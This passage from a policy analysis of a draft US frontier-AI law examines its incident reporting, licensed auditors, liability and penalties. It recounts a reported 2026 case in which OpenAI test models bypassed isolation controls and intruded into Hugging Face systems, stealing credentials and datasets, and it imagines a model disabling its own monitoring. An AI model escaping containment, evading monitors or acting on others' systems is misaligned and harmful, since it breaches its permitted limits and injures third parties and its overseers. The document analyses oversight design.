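Members of the public could use the same confidential system, so an outside researcher, a customer or the victim of an attack could report an incident that the developer had missed or concealed. CAISI's director must review every report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public. That is understandable, because a public form will attract many low-quality reports, but the director should at least have to screen them for urgent ones.

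The public would learn about incidents only through a yearly report to Congress and the President, starting in January 2028. It would contain anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents the director had reviewed, and would leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports would probably be vague because the draft would cover only a handful of companies, which makes it hard to describe an incident in detail without identifying the company.

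Companies are more candid when their reports stay confidential. For decades, pilots have reported near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes individual reports so that other pilots can learn from them. The draft has no equivalent process for sharing reports among developers. If one developer discovered that its models could escape a widely used type of test environment, CAISI would have no clear duty to warn the others. The sponsors could require CAISI to send technical warnings to other developers without naming the company involved.

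### Risks from a company's own use of its models

The draft would create a second confidential channel, open only to large frontier developers. They could use it to report to CAISI's director on catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including unreleased models.

Risk reports could be very valuable because they could warn the government before something goes wrong, while incident reports are due only afterward. For example, a company might report that a model it relies on for research can disable the software that monitors it.

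But the draft does not require developers to send these reports. It tells the director to set up "a mechanism" for them within 180 days, and nothing in Section 111 obliges developers to use it or sets a schedule. The same section, by contrast, says developers "shall" report critical safety incidents. Companies with the most worrying results would have the least reason to volunteer them. The omission may be an oversight, since the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to report such risks, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

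### How the draft would have handled the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The draft was not law, but the incident is a good test of its reporting rules.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident publicly, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible, though it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

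OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack. Its later *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explained that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

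Assuming the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, as OpenAI's leading models almost certainly are, this was a critical safety incident, because the isolation controls were a risk-mitigation measure and they failed. Isolation matters most when other safeguards are off, so OpenAI would have had a weak case if it had replied that the controls belonged to the test environment and not to the model, or that it had deliberately switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test. The incident also fits any ordinary meaning of "loss of control", since the models were acting on another company's systems, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge. One of the models was unreleased, but the duty covers every frontier model a developer has.

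The deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. The security company Rescana published a timeline, which gives these results:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Effect under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | A model tries to break out of OpenAI's test environment | None, unless OpenAI noticed |
| 11 to 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins, and Hugging Face contains it | Hugging Face could file a report as a member of the public |
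| 18 to 19 July | OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its internal logs | The 15 days probably start |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | None, because the announcement is voluntary |
| 2 to 3 August | | OpenAI's report to CAISI is due |

OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident publicly nearly two weeks before its confidential report to CAISI would have been due. Even if it had noticed the escape on 9 July, the report would have been due on 24 July, after the public announcement. The 24-hour rule probably would not have applied, because stolen credentials and datasets do not normally put anyone in imminent physical danger. It might have applied if the models had entered a hospital's network.

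By the end of July, ThaiCERT was reporting that OpenAI had found more affected organizations than it first disclosed, including customer environments on other AI infrastructure services. OpenAI could have included these in a report filed at the deadline. Anything it found later would have called for an amendment, for which the draft sets no deadline. The draft would not have required OpenAI to tell the affected organizations, although other laws or contracts might have. This is a serious gap, because a victim that does not know its credentials were stolen has no reason to replace them.

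The draft also would not have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, stop testing the experimental model or fix the test environment. CAISI could have ordered an extra audit. OpenAI would also have had to keep any commitments about incident response in its published framework, so if it had committed there to suspending tests after an escape, the draft would have required it to do so.

The draft would not have required a public account either. The companies chose to release the information that the public did get, though under a lot of pressure. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Within days, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's eventual technical report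 is more than 30 pages long and sets out planned changes to its security, monitoring and incident response.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and chose to publish it before OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause, but it would be a mistake to rely on victims doing this again. If the victim had kept quiet, OpenAI could have complied with the draft by sending CAISI a short confidential report, and the public might have seen only an anonymous entry in the yearly summary almost a year and a half later. A better rule would require a public summary within, say, 90 days of any incident in which a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems, with unfixed vulnerabilities redacted.

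### Access for open-source maintainers

Section 311 of the draft includes a duty concerning open-source software, which most coverage left out. Volunteers and small organizations maintain much of the code that banks, hospitals and governments depend on, and they often lack time to look for security flaws. A model that helps attackers find those flaws can also help maintainers fix them. OpenAI made a similar point about security teams after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

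Under Section 311, a large frontier developer would have to give eligible maintainers access, for cybersecurity purposes, to any of its frontier models that the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) determines to have cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities. Nearly every current frontier model can write software, so the agency could designate almost all of them.

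A maintainer would have to meet four conditions:

- The software is in wide use, as shown by download figures, surveys or other evidence.
- The maintainer needs more resources, or the software would benefit from automated scanning by a capable model, and the maintainer can make good use of the help.
- The maintainer is based in the United States.
- CISA, in consultation with CAISI, has determined that the software is critical.

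The third condition excludes many important projects. The lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, lives in Sweden. American companies and agencies would be safer if that developer had access too, so the condition should depend on where people use the software. CISA could also award grants to eligible maintainers, but the draft does not set an amount.

Developers could place "reasonable controls" on access, which might include identity checks, logging and limits on what the model will do. These would help stop an attacker from posing as a maintainer. The draft does not mention price, so a developer could offer access at its normal rates and argue that it had complied, which would do little for an unpaid maintainer. CISA could address price in the rules it would have 90 days to write, but Section 311 contains no penalty for a developer that refuses access.

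The duty also covers models that a developer has not released. CISA could designate a powerful hacking model that a company was keeping to itself, and the company would then have to let outside maintainers use it. Letting them scan their own software with it would count as deploying the model, so the company would have to publish a transparency report on it. The drafters may not have noticed this, but it is a fairly good outcome, because outsiders would learn that the model existed and what its tests had found.

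### Fees, and testing that stays voluntary

Under Section 102, CAISI's director would have to set any fees for large frontier developers by rule, after public comment, and could not collect more than the center spends. The money would go into a separate account that CAISI could use without an appropriation from Congress. If Congress never provided the $100 million a year that the draft authorizes, fees could still pay for staff to read incident reports.

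The fees could be substantial for some companies. If CAISI spent $100 million a year and recovered it all equally from five developers, each would pay $20 million. That is trivial for the largest laboratories but about 4 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The draft leaves the formula to the director, and a fee proportional to revenue would be fairer. Developers might also object that the fees could fund all of CAISI's work, including its evaluations of foreign AI systems, rather than only its oversight of the developers paying them.

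None of these duties requires a company to submit a model to the government for testing. Section 401 would create a voluntary test program run by the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would be open to any vendor of foundation models, or of AI agents and robots built on them, regardless of revenue or computing power. The program would last seven years, four years longer than the reporting duties.

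Only the company and the program's staff could see information the company marked confidential, so CAISI would not automatically receive the results. But if government testers found a way around a frontier model's safeguards and told the developer, the developer would arguably have discovered a failure of its risk-mitigation measures and would have to report it within 15 days. That might lead some companies to avoid the tests, which is another argument for narrowing the definition of a critical safety incident.

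## How would outside auditors check the largest developers?

Section 112 of the draft would require every large frontier developer to hire a federally licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO). Developers would write their own frameworks and report their own incidents, so the IVO would be the main outside check on whether they did either properly.

The IVO is still mostly an idea. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes it as "a novel kind of private auditor". Virginia's legislature considered licensing IVOs this year but chose to have the idea studied instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same kinds of technology as the companies they check. This is plausible because a private firm can usually hire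 people and buy computing power faster than an agency can. But each developer would choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### Getting a licence, and losing one

To become an IVO, an organization would have to submit a plan to CAISI's director. The plan would have to explain how the applicant would judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate, check compliance with the law, prescribe corrective action and verify that the developer took it, and keep its methods up to date. The director could appoint panels of experts on particular risks to advise on applications.

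To grant a licence, the director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant audits achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because an auditor cannot ensure that someone else's model is safe. The director would presumably ask only whether the applicant's methods are good enough to detect a problem.

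The schedule is very tight. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO within one year of enactment, and CAISI might have no director for the first five months. That would leave seven months to propose licensing rules, consider public comments, issue the rules and review applications. The draft sets no deadline for the rules and has no provision for a case where nobody is licensed in time. A court would be unlikely to fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor when none had a licence, but it would be better to count the developers' deadline from when CAISI has licensed at least two IVOs.

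Reviews would then follow every six months. Section 112 expires three years after enactment, so a developer that hired its IVO on the last permitted day would go through about four reviews, the last ending when the section expires.

CAISI's rules would have to require the director to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
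- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its obligations under Section 112.
- It is unable, for any other reason, to verify acceptable mitigation.

An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, which could discourage it from being honest about its mistakes. Suppose an IVO approves a model in March and discovers in June that the model can help a novice make a nerve agent. The IVO must report this to CAISI within seven days, but the report would also be evidence for taking away its licence. That gives the IVO a strong motive to decide that the finding is less serious than it is. The rule should exempt mistakes that an IVO promptly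 reports, unless it was careless in making them.

### Compliance and adequacy

An IVO would check whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, and judge whether that framework and the developer's other safety practices are good enough.

Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model only if the model scores below 20 percent on a test of hacking ability. To check compliance, the IVO would examine the test records to confirm that the company tested the right model, that it scored below 20 percent, and that nobody discarded an earlier run with a worse score. To judge adequacy, the IVO would ask whether the test is hard enough, whether 20 percent is a sensible limit, and whether the company should also have tested the model with better tools.

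Compliance checks are closer to ordinary auditing, and many firms could learn to do them. But these checks accomplish little when the framework is weak. Under xAI's old honesty condition, for example, an auditor that checked only compliance would have had to pass a model that lied 49 percent of the time.

The compliance task also covers transparency reports and incident reports. An IVO could search a developer's internal records for evidence of stolen weights or failed safeguards that the company never reported to CAISI. This may be one of the most useful parts of the audit, since nobody else outside the company could easily find these omissions.

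### What the auditor sees and reports

Developers would have to give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. They could impose security and confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access.

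The draft does not specify whether an IVO could run its own tests on a model, or on a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The draft's word "systems" probably covers both, but CAISI should settle this in its rules. An auditor that only reads a company's test results cannot tell whether a better test would have found something worse.

After each review, the IVO would send CAISI a report containing:

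- the scope of the audit, the period it covered, the materials the IVO reviewed and the methods it used
- any limits on the IVO's ability to do the work
- a detailed assessment of the developer's efforts to comply with its framework and the law
- a detailed assessment of whether its safety practices are adequate for each category of catastrophic risk
- any failures or material weaknesses in compliance
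- the corrective actions needed to reach an acceptable level of mitigation
- an assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority
- a signed statement that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO is qualified and free of conflicts of interest

CAISI could order extra audits to verify compliance, to reproduce an earlier finding, to see whether a developer had carried out recommendations, or to follow a significant change in risk, such as after a critical safety incident. (The text allows CAISI to require audits "more frequently than once every 12 months", although the regular ones are already due every six. This looks like a leftover from a version with yearly audits.)

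Between reviews, an IVO would have to file a supplemental report if new information showed that one of its earlier findings no longer held, that its recommendations would no longer be enough, or that something the developer had told CAISI after an audit was no longer accurate. A new capability or a change to the model could trigger such a report. The U.S. House of Representatives bill text sets these deadlines:

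| Step | After a regular audit | After the IVO finds a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to CAISI | No deadline | Within 7 days of its finding |
| Developer responds to CAISI and attaches the IVO's opinion of its response | Within 30 days of the audit's completion | Within 7 days of the IVO's report |
| Developer tells the IVO what it has actually done | Within 14 days of its response | Within 21 days of the IVO's report |

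The developer sends its final update only to the IVO, so CAISI might not learn for months whether the company did what it had promised. Sending CAISI a copy as well would take little extra work.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the IVO's reports, but the public could not see them. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of the findings across all companies. Readers might learn, for example, that two of five developers had serious weaknesses in their safeguards, but not which two.

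Under the draft, information that companies give CAISI for its general duties cannot be used to regulate them. Running the audit system is one of those duties, so the ban could also be read to cover audit findings. A court would probably not read it that way, because another provision requires CAISI to refer matters arising from audits to the Attorney General. But a developer facing a penalty would argue that the ban applies, and the sponsors could prevent that argument by adding an express exception.

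### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The standard for adequacy is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 101 defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps nearly the same test.

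Here is an invented example. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $1 trillion in harm. If each life is worth $10 million, which is somewhat less than American agencies have typically assumed, that is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the harm:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the developer claims that the model will produce $5 billion a year in benefits, it passes. But modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

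| Version of the example | Expected loss per year | Benefits per year | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| The chance of disaster is 1 percent | $10 billion | $5 billion | No |
| An existing model with negligible risk already provides $4.5 billion of the benefits | $1 billion | $5 billion in total, $0.5 billion extra | Only if the total counts |
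| Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control each carry an expected loss of $2 billion | $6 billion in total | $5 billion | Only if the auditor takes each risk separately |

The draft does not say whether auditors should count all of a model's benefits or only those people would not have without it. They should count only the latter. The draft is also unclear about whether to add the risks together. The definition refers to a model's overall "level of catastrophic risk", but the auditor must assess mitigation "for each category". An auditor that compared all of a model's benefits with each category of risk separately could approve the model even if its total expected harm exceeded those benefits.

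The probability is the hardest figure to estimate, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. An auditor would have to break it into steps. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use the model to cause a disaster, the safeguards fail against 1 percent of them, and 1 percent of the groups that get help succeed:

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If each of those three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 27 times higher, or 2.7 percent, and the expected loss is $27 billion. Errors that large are plausible for events nobody has observed, so two competent auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

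The developer would supply many of the figures because it has the sales forecasts, usage data and most of the test results. The IVO would propose the method in its plan, and CAISI would decide whether to accept it. The draft does not require the IVO to make its own estimate of the benefits, and a company that needs a larger estimate could add more possible benefits, such as another disease its model might help to cure. CAISI could limit this by publishing standard assumptions about what counts as a benefit, how to value lives and how to treat uncertainty.

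The test also does not require companies that already pass to take further precautions, even those worth far more than they cost. In the original example, suppose a filter costing $20 million a year would halve the risk, preventing $500 million a year in expected harm. The standard would not require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British workplace safety law takes a better approach by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The draft could require the same of developers in addition to its overall test.

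Regulators often weigh benefits against risks, as the sponsors could reasonably point out. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs on that basis, but it makes the decision itself, using evidence from clinical trials, and the patients who take the risk are mostly the ones who benefit. The benefits of a frontier model go largely to its developer and customers, while a pandemic could kill people who have never used the model.

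### Illinois's simpler rule

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported.

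The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The state does not license auditors or approve them in advance, so each developer would judge for itself whether its auditor was qualified, at least until the Attorney General objected.

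The Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, and does not have to judge whether the framework would keep risk to an acceptable level. The text limits the audit to that section, though Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations generally. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would not have to look for incidents that the developer had failed to report.

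Illinois's law is stronger than the draft in two respects, though, and the sponsors should copy both. First, it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The draft leaves these matters to CAISI's rules. Second, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. Customers, journalists and rival companies could then see that an auditor had found a serious problem, which would give the developer a considerable incentive to fix it.

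### Auditors who depend on their clients

Bullock argues that a system like Illinois's will tend to produce lenient auditors. Developers choose and pay their auditors, and they prefer ones who cause little trouble. Strict auditors lose clients to more accommodating ones, so those who stay in business compete to be easy to deal with. Eventually, a developer's main reason not to hire an auditor who approves everything is the possibility of being sued after a disaster.

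Bullock attributes this to the limits of state government rather than to the way Illinois wrote its law. In Bullock's view, no state has the capacity to run a complicated technical program for companies mostly based elsewhere, and the Illinois law includes no explicit power to make detailed rules. CAISI would have that power. It could set minimum audit requirements, prohibit conflicts of interest, make IVOs disclose their funding and revoke the licences of those that did poor work. An auditor that could lose its whole business over one careless audit would be much less eager to please a client.

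This is a good argument for licensing, but licensing would not remove an IVO's incentive to be lenient. Suppose an IVO has three clients that each pay it $10 million a year. If a harsh report drives one away, the IVO immediately loses a third of its income. If it is too lenient, the chance that CAISI will catch it may be small, and any penalty may be years away. Having few potential clients in the market makes this worse, because a lost client is hard to replace.

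An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but its revenue would come from AI developers. CAISI would have to define independence in a way that allows this revenue, perhaps by barring IVOs only from consulting for AI companies or owning shares in them.

A stronger remedy would be for CAISI to assign each developer an IVO and pay the IVO from a common fund. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that this can work. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who measure factory pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was really above it. The economists randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much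 more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

CAISI could already charge large developers fees, so the money would be easy to collect. But the draft requires the developer to "retain" its IVO, and CAISI probably could not make that choice for the developer by rule, so Congress would have to change the text.

### Lessons from company accounts

The draft borrows much of its approach from the audits of company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it, so the firm had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron.

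Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a public company's managers assess their own controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them. Similarly, under the draft, the developer writes its own framework, and the IVO judges both the framework and the company's internal controls. The draft's term "material weakness" also comes from financial auditing.

Companies still pay their auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the law limits the pressure this puts on auditors. Independent directors, rather than managers, hire the auditor. The lead partner has to change every five years, and auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. The draft's licensing system gives CAISI a similar supervisory role, and CAISI could adopt most of the other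 safeguards by rule.

These safeguards have not made financial audits reliably good. The Board's staff reported serious deficiencies in over 40 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, although it tends to select riskier ones. Financial auditors also have two advantages that IVOs would lack. They work from detailed accounting standards developed over decades, whereas an IVO would have to estimate the probability of unprecedented disasters. Their conclusions are also public, so a company's share price may fall if it discloses a material weakness. The draft keeps audit reports secret, so investors and customers could not put pressure on a developer that did badly.

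### Immunity from suit

Section 112 would also remove the deterrent that Bullock expects to remain in Illinois. With one exception, nobody could sue an IVO for losses caused by a catastrophic risk that materialized from a model, provided the IVO had a licence when it audited the model. A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes this too broadly, as immunity from claims of loss from any model the IVO has audited, leaving out the exception and the limit to catastrophic risks.

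The exception, for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, is extremely narrow. The draft takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, a defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk. The victim must prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and usually cannot demand the IVO's documents until the court has refused to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the law and CAISI's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

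The drafters seem to have copied the vaccine law in a hurry. One clause still requires the victim to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure" that someone administered to them, which makes no sense for an AI audit.

The exception covers only death and injury, so an IVO would keep its immunity for property damage even if it had lied. Suppose an IVO certified safeguards it knew did not work, and the model then destroyed $5 billion of data in a cyberattack without hurting anyone. The victims could recover nothing from the IVO. CAISI could revoke the IVO's licence, and prosecutors might charge it with making false statements to the government, but the draft includes no fine for an IVO that misrepresents its findings.

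Some protection from liability is reasonable. A catastrophe could cause losses thousands of times greater than an auditing firm's assets, and few insurers would cover that risk. Without a limit on liability, the most careful firms might stay out of the market and leave it to firms with little to lose. But a cap would solve this problem without granting complete immunity. Congress could, for example, limit an IVO's liability for negligence to ten times its audit fee, and remove the cap for deliberate lies. Auditors would then risk losing money if they were careless, and insurers could price the risk.

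### What happens after a bad finding?

Suppose an IVO concludes that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, and recommends withdrawing the model until the developer has improved its filters. Within 30 days of the audit's completion, the developer must send CAISI a summary of the findings and "any actions" it has taken or intends to take, with the IVO's signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Two weeks later, the developer must tell the IVO what corrective actions, "if any", it has taken.

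The developer would still comply with every step if it reported that it had done nothing and planned to do nothing, attached the IVO's opinion that this was inadequate, and kept selling the model.

Bullock, too, objects that a large developer may not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's recommendations if it avoids the violations the draft penalizes. Those violations are failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, not filing a response after a regular audit, misrepresenting the facts in that response, and failing to keep records.

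The gap mainly affects findings about whether a framework is adequate, the judgment that makes the draft more ambitious than Illinois's law. A developer that breaks a promise in its own framework violates Section 111, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But the draft provides no clear penalty if the developer kept all its promises and they were too weak, so findings about adequacy are the hardest to enforce.

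An IVO must refer a developer to the Attorney General, within seven days, only if the developer's "failure to comply with this section" poses an imminent catastrophic risk. DLA Piper describes referral more broadly, as mandatory in matters involving such a risk. But a developer that hired its auditor, opened its records and filed its paperwork would have complied with Section 112, so the IVO would not have to refer it, however dangerous its model. CAISI would still learn of the danger from the IVO's report and could warn other agencies, but the draft gives it no clear power to order a fix.

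CAISI might try to require developers, by rule, to carry out the corrective action their IVOs prescribe. Section 112 requires CAISI's rules to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and an IVO's plan must include a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. A generous reading of these provisions would allow such a rule. However, the mention of licences suggests that the Section 112 clause concerns misconduct by IVOs, so a court might well reject that reading.

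Bullock reports that Trahan's office was open to fixing the problem, and the FRONTIER Act later added a corrective-action procedure. A sensible rule would set a deadline for developers to either carry out a recommendation or propose an alternative that the IVO accepts. CAISI should decide any dispute and issue the final order, because American courts have long been wary of laws that let one private company regulate another.

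Even without such a rule, a bad report would put some pressure on a developer. State attorneys general who had opted in would see it. Victims could probably obtain it through a court, but only after the model had caused harm. A company that had ignored a written warning would then be in a very weak position.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

With five large developers and two regular reviews of each per year, IVOs would carry out ten reviews annually, plus any that CAISI ordered. Three or four competent organizations could probably manage that.

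It is much less clear that outside auditors could do the work well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a different proposal, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, and concluded that its most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods and outputs that "do not yet exist". The draft would have the same problem, because an IVO would need methods for judging every category of catastrophic risk before it could get a licence.

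Supporters of IVOs also acknowledge the problem. A member of Fathom, the organization that devised the IVO, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that a few independent laboratories are making progress but "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Fathom wants Congress to adopt its idea, so it has an interest in portraying current oversight as poor, but it has little reason to exaggerate how hard the job would be for the auditors it proposes.

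The independence requirement would further shrink the pool of possible auditors. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or used to and still own shares. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research have tested models with the cooperation of the leading developers, and CAISI would have to decide how much past collaboration disqualifies an auditor. The large accounting firms have plenty of auditing experience but much less experience testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

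If CAISI applied the licensing standard strictly at the end of the first year, it might therefore license nobody, and if it relaxed the standard, developers could advertise a federally licensed auditor's approval that meant very little. It would be better to introduce the two tasks separately. Compliance audits could begin after one year, because the necessary skills largely exist. Judgments about adequacy could follow once CAISI had published methods and tried them out with a few developers. However, this would delay the more valuable half of the audit under a law that lasts only three years.

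## How would the duties be enforced, and how would employees who report violations be protected?

Under the draft, the United States Attorney General and, under certain conditions, state attorneys general could enforce the rules by taking a developer to court. CAISI could not itself fine a developer for breaking them.

### Penalties of up to $1 million a day

The House discussion draft sets a civil penalty of "not more than $1,000,000 per violation" for breaking the rules in Section 111 on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Large developers would face the same penalty for certain violations of the audit rules in Section 112, such as failing to hire an auditor.

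A developer that reported the theft of its weights five days late could therefore owe up to $5 million, and one that published the transparency report 60 days after releasing a model could owe up to $60 million.

Analysts disagree about whether penalties add up when a developer breaks several rules at once. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests the draft may be less stringent than the state laws because it caps penalties for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, whereas a state might penalize several violations on the same day. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan refers to fines of "up to $1M per day". Others think the penalties for separate violations would add up.

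The wording favours adding up the penalties for different violations. The limit applies to each violation, and the sentence about days only turns one long violation into many. Nothing in the wording merges different violations into one. If a large developer has not published a framework and has also released two models without transparency reports, that is three violations, so the maximum would be $3 million a day. The phrase in the sponsors' summary probably refers to a single violation.

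The draft doesn't explain how to count violations. If a framework omits three required items, a court could count one violation or three, and counting three would triple the maximum penalty.

For a single violation that lasts a year, the maximum is:

365 × $1 million = $365 million

How much that hurts depends on the size of the company:

| Annual revenue | Maximum penalty for one year-long violation, as a share of revenue |
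|---|---|
| $30 billion | 1.2 percent |
| $500 million | 73 percent |
| $60 million | 608 percent |

A penalty that could bankrupt a small developer would cost the largest ones less than five days' revenue. The European Union's AI Act handles this better, because it allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models. For a company earning $30 billion a year, the maximum would be $900 million. The sponsors could set the daily maximum at $1 million or 0.01 percent of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For the same company, that would be $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion over a year.

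These figures are maximums, and courts would often impose much less. Many federal laws list factors for judges to consider when setting a penalty, such as how serious the violation was, whether it was deliberate and how much the defendant can afford to pay. The draft has no such list, so the size of a penalty would be hard to predict.

A developer probably couldn't avoid penalties by waiting for Section 111 to expire after three years. A general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law unless that law expressly cancels them, and the draft does not. The Attorney General could therefore sue in the fourth year over a violation from the third.

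### What a court could order

Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to comply. For example, a judge could order the developer to publish an overdue framework or open its records to its auditor. A developer that disobeyed could be held in contempt of court.

Injunctions would also cover some duties that carry no penalty. For example, Section 112 sets no penalty for missing the seven-day deadline to respond when an auditor finds a problem between regular reviews. A court could still order the developer to respond, because an injunction can enforce any part of the section.

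In some cases an injunction could stop a release. The draft forbids developers from deploying a new frontier model without a transparency report, so a judge could order a company to withdraw the model until it published one. A judge could also block a release that the company's own framework ruled out. But an injunction would require a violation, and the draft does not make releasing a dangerous model a violation in itself.

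The June text gives nobody in government the power to approve a frontier model before release or to halt one afterward. The FRONTIER Act later added emergency orders, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### What state attorneys general could do

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that having several enforcers means "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". This is a good reason to involve the states, because a federal administration that was friendly to AI companies, or just busy, might never sue one. The office compares the arrangement to COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, which states can also enforce. In 2019, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle a COPPA case over YouTube brought jointly by the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general.

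Under the draft, state enforcement would work as follows:

1. A state attorney general opts in. There is one opt-in for reports on incidents and internal risks, and another for audits.
2. The state begins to receive non-public reports.
3. If the state decides to sue, it sends the federal Attorney General and CAISI's director a written notice and a copy of its complaint. It must do this before filing the case, or at the same time if earlier notice is not feasible.
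4. The state sues under the federal rules, for the same penalties and injunctions that the federal government could seek.
5. The federal Attorney General may join the case and may appeal.

If the federal Attorney General brought a separate case, the state could not sue the same company over the same violations until that case ended. If the state had already sued, its case would pause and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

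A federal administration could use these rules to protect a company. Suppose California sues a developer that has failed to publish a required report for 200 days, a violation with a maximum penalty of $200 million. The federal Attorney General could file a second case, which would pause California's, and then settle for $1 million. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution, it would end California's case. The Clean Water Act guards against this by letting a government lawsuit block a private one only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" its case. The draft should apply the same condition to federal cases that block state ones.

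A more basic problem is that states might be unable to opt in at all. The Secretary of Commerce would write the rules for opting in, except those for audits, which CAISI's director would write. The draft sets no deadline for either set of rules, and only an attorney general who has opted in may sue. If the Commerce Department never wrote its rules, it could argue that no state had the right to see the reports or enforce the law. The federal government would then be the single point of failure that the sponsors want to avoid. Letting states opt in by letter from the day of enactment would fix this.

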